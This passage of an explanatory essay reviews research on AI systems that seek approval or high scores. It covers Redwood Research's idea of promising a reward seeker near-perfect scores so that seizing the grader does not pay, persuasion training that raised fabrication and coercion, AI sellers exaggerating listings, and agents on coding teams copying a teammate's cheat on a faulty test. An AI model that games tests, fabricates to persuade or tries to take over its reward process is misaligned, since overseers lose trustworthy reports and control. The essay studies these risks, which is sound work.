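Other models show signs of the same thing. Two of them learned to cheat on programming tests while being trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Højmark and colleagues found that, on one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. They also cite METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. GPT-5.5, an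 earlier OpenAI model, had taken no shortcuts in the office tasks, so a clean record in one kind of test may be a poor guide to the next model or to another kind of test.

### Could developers satisfy such an AI cheaply?

Developers can give an AI high scores with almost no resources, which could make a wish for them less dangerous than it sounds. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a wish to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so societies do well to make sure that people can eat without stealing. Similarly, if an AI wants its grader to give it a score of 1, developers could promise it a score close to 1 on every task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. A small bonus for good work would keep it trying.

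Suppose that the AI gets a score of 1 if it seizes control of the grader and 0 if the attempt fails, and that it succeeds with probability *p*. If it cooperates, it gets a score of *c*, provided that the developers keep their promise, which it believes they will do with probability *t*. It will try to seize control if

*p* > *t* × *c*.

An AI that expects an average reward of 0.5 for its work, and trusts that it will get it, needs a better than even chance of success before seizing power is worthwhile. If developers promise it 0.95 and it is 90% sure they will keep their word, it needs a chance of more than 85%. If it is only 50% sure, the figure falls to 47.5%, and the promise makes things no safer than before. Redwood's proposal therefore depends on developers having a record of keeping such promises, even in experiments.

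The opposite argument is that whoever wants approval has a reason to take over its source. Højmark and colleagues say that a reward seeker might, in the extreme case, try to seize the reward process. Controlling the grader secures a perfect score and removes the risk that someone will lower it later. If the AI is strong enough for *p* to be nearly 1, no promise of less than a perfect score will be more attractive than taking over. Redwood concedes this and treats the deal as protection for a limited period in which AI is useful but can't yet overpower people.

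Whether such an AI seeks power also depends on how far ahead it looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI that wants a high score only for its current task must complete a takeover before the score arrives, which is hardly possible if the task takes an hour. An AI that treats its whole working life as one task has more time. A generous score therefore satisfies an AI that cares about each task separately, but only delays one that adds up its scores across tasks, like the AI that kept a charity's accounts.

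A reward seeker with a short horizon might help to restrain other AIs. If it gets a high score for reporting misconduct, it has little reason to protect a copy of itself. It may also reveal itself early, because it would take an easy chance to raise its own score and wouldn't care what happened afterwards. Developers could offer it such a chance in a sealed-off system and see what it does. But they might then train the behaviour away without removing the motive. Redwood Research warns that this could favour an AI that wants above all to stay in use, and such an AI would give up a high score today to avoid suspicion.

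Satisfying one of an AI's motives can strengthen another. If an AI mostly wants high scores but also has some desire for long-term power, guaranteeing the scores leaves it free to pursue power. A satisfied AI may also put less effort into its tasks, although some extra training might correct this.

The proposal suits an AI that wants high scores better than one that wants approval. Developers can enter a 1 in a computer, but they can't admire an AI at will. An AI that wanted sincere admiration would get nothing from a guaranteed score, and pretending to admire it would be deceptive and might not fool it. An AI that wanted more admiration than its rivals would be even harder to satisfy, since developers couldn't rank every AI first. The proposal works best for a goal that has an upper limit and doesn't depend on comparison with others, whereas people's desire for status is often relative or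 unlimited.

### What developers want, and what behaviour can show

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it wants a model that craves approval. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, as OpenAI admitted when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also asks the model not to flatter people and says it doesn't want Claude's sense of security to depend on approval or on never making mistakes.

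Byrnes proposes making approval rewarding, in the hope that this grows into pride in honest work, while Anthropic hopes for something like the honest work without the need for approval. Anthropic's ideal is close to Adam Smith's description of a person who wants to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. But companies still use people's ratings in training, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model can follow the reward signal when it conflicts with a written aim.

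A model's behaviour doesn't show whether it has a drive for approval, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that praises a bad poem may be imitating polite people in its training text. It may have a habit that high ratings strengthened, with no goal behind it. It may be aiming for a high rating, or seeking one to avoid changes that would interfere with some other goal.

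Asking a model whether it has hidden wants reveals little. Redwood's proposal describes two trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice between a certain donation to charity and a likely chance of getting whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. The model denied having hidden wants of this kind both times, though it chose the donation once. A model without such wants would give this answer, but so would one that had learned that people prefer to hear it.

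The experiment with the two copies of o3 gets closer, because it changes what a model believes and tests whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it still can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect another goal. A similar experiment could at least test for a wish to please users. One copy of a model would learn that users enjoy blunt criticism, and another that they hate it. Both would learn that the criticism helps users equally. If the second copy criticised much less, it would care more about what users think of it than about what is good for them.

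## Language models competing for customers, votes and followers

A chatbot that flatters its user has to please one person at a time, while a sales pitch or campaign speech has to please a crowd more than a competitor's does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win contests like these and measured how honest their output remained.

Moloch is a god in the Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children. According to Language Log's *“Moloch's bargain”?*, El and Zou took the name from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about races to the bottom, in which rivals keep giving up things they value to stay competitive.

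### A seller, a candidate and an influencer

El and Zou set their models three tasks:

- **Sales.** The model read the description of an electronic product on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph sales pitch.
- **Elections.** It read the biography of a candidate for the US Congress and wrote a short campaign speech.
- **Social media.** It read a news article and wrote a post meant to get as many likes as possible.

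All three prompts told the model to stay faithful to its source.

The model wrote two versions of each message. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 members of the audience, each with a short biography. For each person, it wrote their thoughts about both versions and chose the one they would buy, vote for or like. Some of the biographies were of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

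El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the version most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. *Text feedback* did the same and also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought. Each trained model then competed against the same model without this training on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

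To detect misconduct, El and Zou showed GPT-4o each message with its source and asked yes-or-no questions. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source, and as populist if it used charged phrases such as "the system is broken". Other questions covered deceptive sales practices and encouragement of harmful or illegal acts. People checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers to each of the five questions. They agreed with 16 of the answers on harmful encouragement and 18 on each of the other four questions.

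### How much misconduct rose

El and Zou summarise their results as 6.3% more sales, 4.9% more votes and 7.5% more engagement, with larger increases in misconduct. The gains are percentage points above an even 50% split, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests.

| | Contests won | Misconduct | Before training | After training | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
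| Sales | 56.3% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Elections | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% |
| Social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
| Social media | 57.5% | Promoting harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% |

Most of this misconduct was rare before training and stayed fairly rare afterwards. Disinformation had the largest relative rise, 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

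A commenter on Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of such figures, and the complaint is fair for the sales figures. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's. Two of the three readings showed no increase. The result for disinformation on social media is much firmer, with 16 to 18 posts flagged before training and 48 to 50 after.

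The summary also combines different training runs. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with the misconduct figure for Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that run. Both sales figures come from Llama, but each comes from a different training method. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model.

Misconduct fell in one setting, where Llama's disinformation on social media dropped from 7.8% of posts to 5.5% after text feedback, even though the model won 52.4% of its contests. When Qwen learned to sell through rejection fine-tuning, it won almost exactly half of its contests, but its deceptive pitches rose from about 9 to 15.

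Deception can't explain most of the success either. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches Llama wrote after text feedback. Even if all of them had won, they would have accounted for only about 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. The models seem mostly to have become better at writing appealing text, with some misconduct as a by-product.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist rhetoric and deceptive marketing rose again, by averages of 19% and 18%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, although the models gained more votes than they had with the first audience. Harmful encouragement fell by about 6%.

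### Why an audience can favour invention

One trained model's ad described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another model wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the figure in the article was at least 78. The audience saw the two competing messages but not the source, so it could reward a vivid detail without knowing it was false.

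Some arithmetic shows how this affects training. Suppose that a share *s* of a model's messages contain an invented detail, and that such a message beats an honest one with probability *w*. If the model writes messages in pairs, the share of winners with an invented detail is

*s* + *s*(1 − *s*)(2*w* − 1).

If *s* is 10% and *w* is 60%, then 11.8% of the winning messages contain an invention. A model that imitates the winners will invent slightly more than before, even if it has no wish to win or deceive. If the audience dislikes inventions and *w* is 40%, the share falls to 8.2%. This kind of selection can at most double the rate, so the near-tripling in Qwen's posts must also have another cause. Perhaps the model learned a general style that uses more numbers.

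The prompt always included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, but training rewarded messages that broke that instruction whenever the audience preferred them.

A rival can make this worse. An honest pitch that would sell well enough alone can lose to one that promises more, so the honest seller is under pressure to promise more too. Anna similarly had reason to sabotage Bea once she cared about being ahead. El and Zou's design doesn't test this, because no model adapted to a rival's messages during training. Choosing between two versions written by the same model is also very close to ordinary RLHF.

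### Persuading a juror without a rival

Misconduct can rise even without a competitor. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B play the prosecutor in real cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. In three messages, the prosecutor tried to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

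The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, which made fabricated claims easier to spot. Against a stubborn juror who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the untrained Qwen3-4B raised it to 59% on average, and the trained one raised it to 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also became more coercive, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

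Not all of these fabrications were lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the models answered less accurately as training went on. They made more mistakes when they had to answer as a prosecutor.

Rewards other than approval can have such effects. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to maximize its profit from bargaining, and it became a stronger negotiator but less honest. The common factor may be that the model is rewarded for an outcome that lying helps to produce.

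### Sellers that can see each other's listings

Rivalry seems to matter more in markets where sellers can watch and copy one another. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such markets from real tools advertised as collecting data from Amazon or Instagram. Ten tools competed on each platform. In every round, an AI seller saw a sample of its own tool's output, all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its instructions were to get selected more often, with no other objective and no mention of honesty or exaggeration. AI buyers then chose tools based only on the descriptions.

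The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which claims were true. They tested five commercial models as sellers, without extra training, over 19 rounds of rewriting. In all 20 markets, the final descriptions promised more kinds of data than the originals. On Amazon, the average original description promised 0.4 kinds of data that the tool usually failed to deliver. That average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models and to 5.6 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

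With the four milder models, buyers found working tools about as often as before. The Gemini sellers copied the most popular listings until buyers could hardly tell the tools apart and mostly took whichever came first. Buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from almost 90% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would get by choosing at random. The best tool's share of sales fell from about 63% to 11%.

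All the sellers faced the same incentive, so the difference between them came from the models. Competition pushed every model towards exaggeration, but four of the five did not come close to ruining the market.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about rivalry. In its simulated shops, AI merchants made up almost nothing when their products were distinctive, but made up far more when many merchants sold the same things.

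### Would real audiences respond the same way?

El and Zou tested some of their sales pitches on people. Across 925 choices, 38 participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, very close to the result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal carries over to real buyers. It is only weak evidence about deception, because at the rates GPT-4o found, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been deceptive. El and Zou also point out that real users know things a simulated audience doesn't, and may punish false claims.

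In a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

People don't necessarily trust an honest model more, either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models shifted belief substantially in both directions, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI. However, arguments against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants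 wrote afterwards, while arguments for it had little, perhaps because people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe.

What wins approval also depends on the audience. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained models to predict the engagement that real posts received on three social networks. On X, insults and toxicity were associated with more sharing, and respect and nuance with less. On Mastodon, reasoning, nuance and compassion were associated with more sharing. A model trained to win shares on Mastodon might therefore learn to be more civil than one trained on X. But when Törnberg had a program rewrite political posts to attract more attention, the versions that kept to the facts had much smaller predicted gains than those that didn't.

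### Winning approval without wanting it

El and Zou's models became better at winning approval, but the experiment doesn't show that they wanted it. Training favored the messages that won, and a habit of writing such messages would produce the same results as a desire to be liked. Researchers could look for this desire by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what voters like, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3 and what its grader likes.

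The models also had no opportunity to seek power. Each wrote a single paragraph and couldn't spend money, silence a critic or damage a rival's message the way the French students could damage a rival's score. Their misconduct resembles pandering more than a grab for control. Any power gained from the speeches would go to the candidate, who could win office with a misleading campaign that neither the candidate nor the model had planned.

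Tang's sellers did aim to be chosen, but only because their instructions told them to. They too could change only their own descriptions, so nobody knows whether they would have sabotaged a competitor.

### Making honesty pay

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep their prosecutor models honest. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt and training on examples of honest persuasion both helped at first, but the benefit shrank as the models learned what persuaded the juror. Models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in their reasoning just before using it. Other models were trained to recognise fabricated claims and did so almost perfectly, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as models without this training.

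Deducting points for each kind of misconduct worked better. It cut the number of dishonest or coercive tactics by more than half, though false claims were harder to reduce than coercion. The penalised models became only about a quarter more persuasive, a much smaller gain than without the penalty. Starting training with honest examples written by a stronger model improved both results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from training for honesty, which lowered one model's rate of deception from 21% to 17–18%.

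Asking sellers to be honest sometimes helps. The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when one sentence asked them to claim only what their tools returned. But Yang and colleagues found fabrication rates of 63–80% among competing merchants instructed to be honest, and a seller who profits from exaggeration has little reason to include such an instruction. Tang and colleagues suggest that marketplaces publish their own records of what each tool returns so that buyers can check the claims.

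Where a marketplace can't check claims, it can still use complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a merchant's star rating by

*c* × (1 + *λ* × reputation) × (complaint rate − *τ*),

with no penalty if complaints are below *τ*, the level that honest sellers get by mistake. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The penalty grows with reputation because buyers look less closely at sellers they trust. In simulations, honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty.

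The lower rating reduced dishonest merchants' sales but barely changed what they wrote. They became more honest only when a note after each drop prompted them to reconsider what might have caused it. Merchants whose ratings couldn't fall kept inventing features. The others went back to inventing them once their ratings recovered if they had no lasting reminder.

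## Status and reputation among AI agents

The AI merchants competed for buyers who cared only about what the merchants were selling. Agents that work or talk together can also judge one another, and researchers have studied whether this changes how they behave. In some older experiments, the agents cared about reputation because their designers built that motive in.

### Agents that dislike doing less than their share

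McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used a simple video game called Clean Up. Five players share an orchard and a river, and each apple earns the player who picks it one point. Pollution builds up in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it gets dirtier, until they stop growing. Anyone can clean the river, but nobody can clean and pick apples at the same time, so each player would like the others to do the cleaning.

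The agents were not language models. They started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error. Ordinary agents of this kind usually fail to cooperate in Clean Up, so McKee and colleagues added two penalties to the reward:

reward = apples − *α* × (cleaning below the group average) − *β* × (cleaning above the group average).

They set *α* between 2.4 and 3.0 and *β* between 0.16 and 0.20. If *α* is 2.7, *β* is 0.18 and the agents in a group remove an average of 10 units of pollution, an agent that removes 6 units loses 10.8 points and one that removes 14 loses 0.72.

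McKee and colleagues give their agents what they call a motivation for reputation. It penalizes an agent mainly for cleaning less than the others, and slightly for cleaning more, because the others are then taking advantage of that agent. An agent therefore gains nothing from coming first. But the penalty still depends on how much the others clean, so an agent that has fallen behind could also reduce its penalty by getting them to clean less.

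In the identifiable version of the game, each player had a different colour and could see how much everyone had cleaned recently. In the anonymous version, the other players all looked the same, and the agents received scrambled information about who had cleaned. The researchers trained 120 agents for each version and tested them in groups of five. Identifiable agents cleaned more, so their groups earned more. They also took turns at the river instead of each looking after one stretch.

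The researchers then had 120 people play both versions in groups of five, for money. People also cleaned more, earned more and took turns more when they were identifiable.

Anonymity's effect on the agents is unsurprising, because their penalties depended on the information that the researchers had scrambled. The turn-taking is more impressive, since nobody programmed it and people also took turns. But this similarity to people doesn't show that people have the same motive. Players could also pay 4 points to fine someone 40, and people may have cleaned more because others could tell whom to fine.

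In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), a later version of the paper, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues link the motive to competitive generosity, like that of the chiefs who held potlatches. They write that the agents prefer to have a better reputation than others, though the formula doesn't reward this. They also report that once the agents had finished learning, the penalties were always small compared with the reward from apples. The motive seems to have worked mostly by getting the agents to try cleaning, which they then kept doing because it brought them more apples.

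A reputation system may achieve little if agents have no drive for approval. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a reputation system alone did not lead learning agents to cooperate, but that they did cooperate when the researchers combined it with built-in rewards.

These agents differ from people who want approval because their penalty depends on how much they actually clean, and other agents' opinions don't affect it, so they can't get a good reputation by only looking busy.

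### The senior expert and the junior trainee

Language models learn from text full of human hierarchies, so they might defer to one another without being specifically rewarded for it. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested this by adapting a 1972 experiment on military rank. In the original, people judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, and changed their answers more readily if they believed their partner outranked them.

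In Barkett's version, two models separately rated the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could change its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

In a pilot, Barkett gave the models different credentials, such as a PhD or years of experience, which made little difference. In the main experiment, Barkett used the instructions to label one model the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and to specify whose judgement took precedence. The table shows how often each model deferred, in about 500 trials per row. The first model was always GPT-4.1-nano. The second was either another copy of it or GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that Barkett considers less capable.

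| Second model | Roles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | First is senior | 24% | 59% |
| Same | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Weaker | First is senior | 37% | 78% |
| Weaker | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Weaker | No information | 76% | 75% |
| Weaker | Second is senior | 77% | 74% |

The roles worked as expected between two copies of the same model. They also seemed to work when the stronger model was senior, since the weaker one deferred in 78% of trials and the stronger one in only 37%. But when Barkett made the weaker model senior, both deferred in about 75% of trials. Barkett concludes that the models had some sense of which was more capable, and that a job title could not override it.

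The numbers don't fit this explanation well. When the roles were equal, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, although it should have trusted its own judgement more. Barkett's published prompts also never specified which model the partner was.

A simpler explanation is that the roles did not affect GPT-3.5-turbo, which deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever the instructions were. GPT-4.1-nano deferred less when it was in charge, but being junior made it defer more only when it was paired with a copy of itself. This may be because a model can defer only if the two ratings differ, and copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. If the mixed pairs disagreed in about 80% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano was already deferring almost every time it could, so a junior role could hardly make it defer more.

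Barkett acknowledges that the models may simply have been following an instruction about whose opinion should count. Both are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Neither could win or lose a role, so the experiment can't show whether a model would try to gain or keep one.

### A social network where only AI agents post

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, gave AI agents something closer to a reputation they could earn. It works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment, vote and join communities, and each has a *karma* score based on the votes it receives. Meta later bought the site, according to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026).

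People set up the agents, usually with OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. At regular intervals, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed about 148,000 agents during the site's first month. They conclude that the agents respond strongly to social rewards, as people do. To measure this, they found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated

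share of posts made afterwards = posts after the most upvoted one / all posts.

This share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% among those in the middle of the karma ranking.

These figures are weak evidence that upvotes made agents post more. If votes have no effect and an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, the average share is

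(*n* − 1) / 2*n*,

which is 33% for an agent with 3 posts, 45% for one with 10 and nearly 50% for one with 100. The 35% in the middle of the ranking is therefore about what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts. The 60% at the top is higher than chance, but votes need not be the reason. On 5 February, Moltbook began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, so agents that had joined early had a reason to post more later.

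Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the short descriptions in their profiles. After their most upvoted post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that matched their descriptions less closely. Agents in general drifted from their descriptions during their first week, so this change may not mean that they gave up their stated interests to please voters. Automatic posts that created units of a cryptocurrency also made up 57% of all posts in the month and 96% of those on 9 February. An agent that started writing these posts would have drifted from its description even if nobody had voted for it.

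The evidence about norms is more convincing. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of those posts were complaints. One agent objected that there were "zero actual conversations". Some complaints came from communities that the flood hadn't reached.

### Votes that nobody seems to want

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied the same site for 40 days and were much less positive. In *Form Without Function*, they argue that Moltbook has all the parts of a social network but hardly any social life.

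More than half of the posts and 97% of the comments received no upvotes. Longer posts got barely more upvotes than shorter ones. Downvotes were rare. Even the ten accounts with the most toxic content, according to an automatic classifier, received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts, and the most popular post by any agent had only 7,858 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts didn't earn their karma by taking part.

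They also found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. A person who wanted admiration would probably look for it in the replies and thank a few people. Until about 1 March, the checklist didn't tell agents to check for replies, and most apparently had no wish of their own to do so.

To find out what did influence the agents, Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instructions with the agents' behaviour. Some changes had large effects:

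- A limit on new agents reduced their average activity on the first day by 88%.
- A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community reduced such posts there by 83%.
- A new checklist told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and the number of daily posts fell by 48%.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed at the same time. Explicit instructions didn't always work. The new checklist also told agents to upvote everything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly. Only four days of data were available after the checklist changed.

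The instructions explain more of the agents' behaviour than the votes do. Several large changes in behaviour followed changes in the instructions, while Feng and colleagues' evidence about votes has no comparison group. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no sign that agents enforced norms, whereas Feng and colleagues found complaints. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because agents can complain about spam without punishing the spammer. Ridicule worked among !Kung hunters because a hunter cared what his neighbours thought and had to go on living with them.

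Ting and colleagues found that agents with more karma tended to have more followers (a correlation of 0.43) and took this as a sign of trust. But their sample was only 3,050 posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation in a much larger sample.

Human owners make agents' behavior harder to interpret. An owner decides whether an agent joins, can write its profile and can tell it what to post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every owner had only one agent and that owners' public profiles had little in common with their agents'. But public profiles don't show what owners tell their agents in private. Feng and colleagues cite research by Ning Li, who used the timing of posts to separate human influence from independent activity. Li found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. An agent's attention-seeking post may therefore reflect its owner's wish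 for attention.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Vaid (2026) avoided many of these problems in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by controlling exactly what each agent saw. The study includes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could be honest, by submitting correct code that failed the test or reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

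When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the higher rate to the statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents read that statement, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

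Cheating then spread quickly. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

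Rejecting cheats discouraged copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a record in which almost all of these cheats were marked as rejected.

The cheating carried over to a second problem, where the record was empty again. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

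Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. There were no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. In these networks, however, the cheating did not carry over to the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

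### Approval, imitation or permission?

Vaid expected AI agents to respond to a group's approval much as people do. The experiments suggest at least three explanations for the cheating. Agents might want their teammates' approval, copy a method that works, or conclude that the rule doesn't really apply.

The table shows how often gpt-5.6-luna cheated in two experiments that varied what the agents read alongside a teammate's cheat.

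| What the agents read | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Labels and the sentence about acceptance | 81 of 84 |
| The sentence without labels | 74 of 84 |
| Labels without the sentence | 68 of 84 |
| Neither | 54 of 84 |
| Neither, but the cheater recommends the method | 53 of 84 |
| Neither, but an honest agent warns against it | 18 of 84 |

A wish to please teammates explains very little of this behavior. The cheater's recommendation had no effect, though it should have made the agents cheat more if they had wanted to fit in. The honest agent's warning worked very well, perhaps because agents dislike disapproval, but perhaps only because it told them which test was wrong and repeated the rule.

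Copying a method explains more of the cheating. Nearly two-thirds of the agents cheated after seeing only a teammate's cheat, with no sign that anyone had accepted it. Many also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. The agents wrote their own code, so they copied the idea, not the text.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because 30 of the 68 single agents cheated after reading one sentence about how acceptance worked, with no cheat to copy. That sentence may have suggested that passing the tests mattered more than the rule. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the record seemed to treat the method as acceptable. Vaid also measured activity inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 matched working alone and 1 matched being told that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 when the model saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same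 cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only mild support.

A fourth possibility is that the agents wanted the acceptance itself. They would be seeking a grader's approval, like the late versions of o3, and teammates would matter only as a source of information about what the grader accepts. Vaid's experiments can't show whether the agents wanted acceptance or were inferring what the rules allow, because the agents learned from the same sentence what was allowed and what would succeed. Researchers could test this by telling some agents that the checker accepts cheats but the project's leaders forbid them, and telling others that the leaders allow cheats but the checker rejects them.

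### Is any of this striving for status?

An agent that strives for status should give something up to gain it and try another way if the first fails. None of these studies found an agent doing that without a reward designed to encourage it. The Clean Up agents gave up time in the orchard, but their designers had built the motive into the reward, and that motive was to keep up rather than to lead. Barkett's models got their roles from the instructions. The agents on Moltbook could have competed for karma, but most didn't even return to their own posts. Vaid's agents broke a rule to pass a test, but they couldn't gain a higher place in the team by doing so.

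This doesn't show that AI agents can't want status. Many of the agents had little reason to care about it, because they existed for one short task or, on Moltbook, remembered nothing between sessions. Reputation matters more to an agent that works with the same colleagues for months and gets better assignments when they think well of it. Researchers could show such agents a ranking that brings no other benefit and let them pay to improve their own place or damage a rival's work, as Charness and colleagues did with the French students.

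### When the approvers are also AIs

Approval from AIs may have very different effects from approval by people, even if no agent wants status, partly because the AI approvers may all be copies of the same model. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of cheats. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given cheat only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all three miss it 10% of the time. Someone who sees three approvals may then think the work is far safer than it is.

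AI approvers' standards are also easier to change than people's. Moltbook's operators, for example, could change what thousands of agents did by editing a file. Whoever writes the approvers' instructions has a lot of influence over what earns approval. If an agent seeking approval could edit those instructions or start up more approvers, it could easily get approval without doing better work.

AI approvers may also fail to withdraw approval when they should. On Moltbook, agents almost never downvoted, so even an agent that cared about its reputation would have learned little from its mistakes. AI approvers can be stricter than this. Vaid's reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, although the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could learn from it.

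People also learn from rejected work, but they rarely see everything their colleagues have tried. In a team of AI agents, one shared file can show a cheat to every member before anyone objects to it. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but when the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82% did so despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.
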